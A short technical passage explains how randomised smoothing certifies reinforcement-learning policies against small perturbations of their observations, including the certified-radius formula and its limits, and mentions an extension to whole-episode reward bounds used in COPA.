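An attacker can also alter what the finished policy observes instead of the training data. Randomised smoothing protects against small changes of this kind by running the policy on many copies of an observation, each with random noise added, and taking the most common action. A small change to the observation affects the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an action chosen with probability p above 1/2 remains the most common under any change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1, this is 0.13 if p is 90% and 0.23 if p is 99%. The length combines the changes to all the numbers in the observation, so if an attacker alters every pixel of a large image, the guarantee covers only a slight change to each. More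 noise extends the certified distance if the majority stays clear, but it also obscures the observation. The designer has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and it covers one decision at a time. An earlier method combines smoothing with a search over possible paths to bound the reward over a whole episode, and Wu and colleagues adapted that search for COPA.
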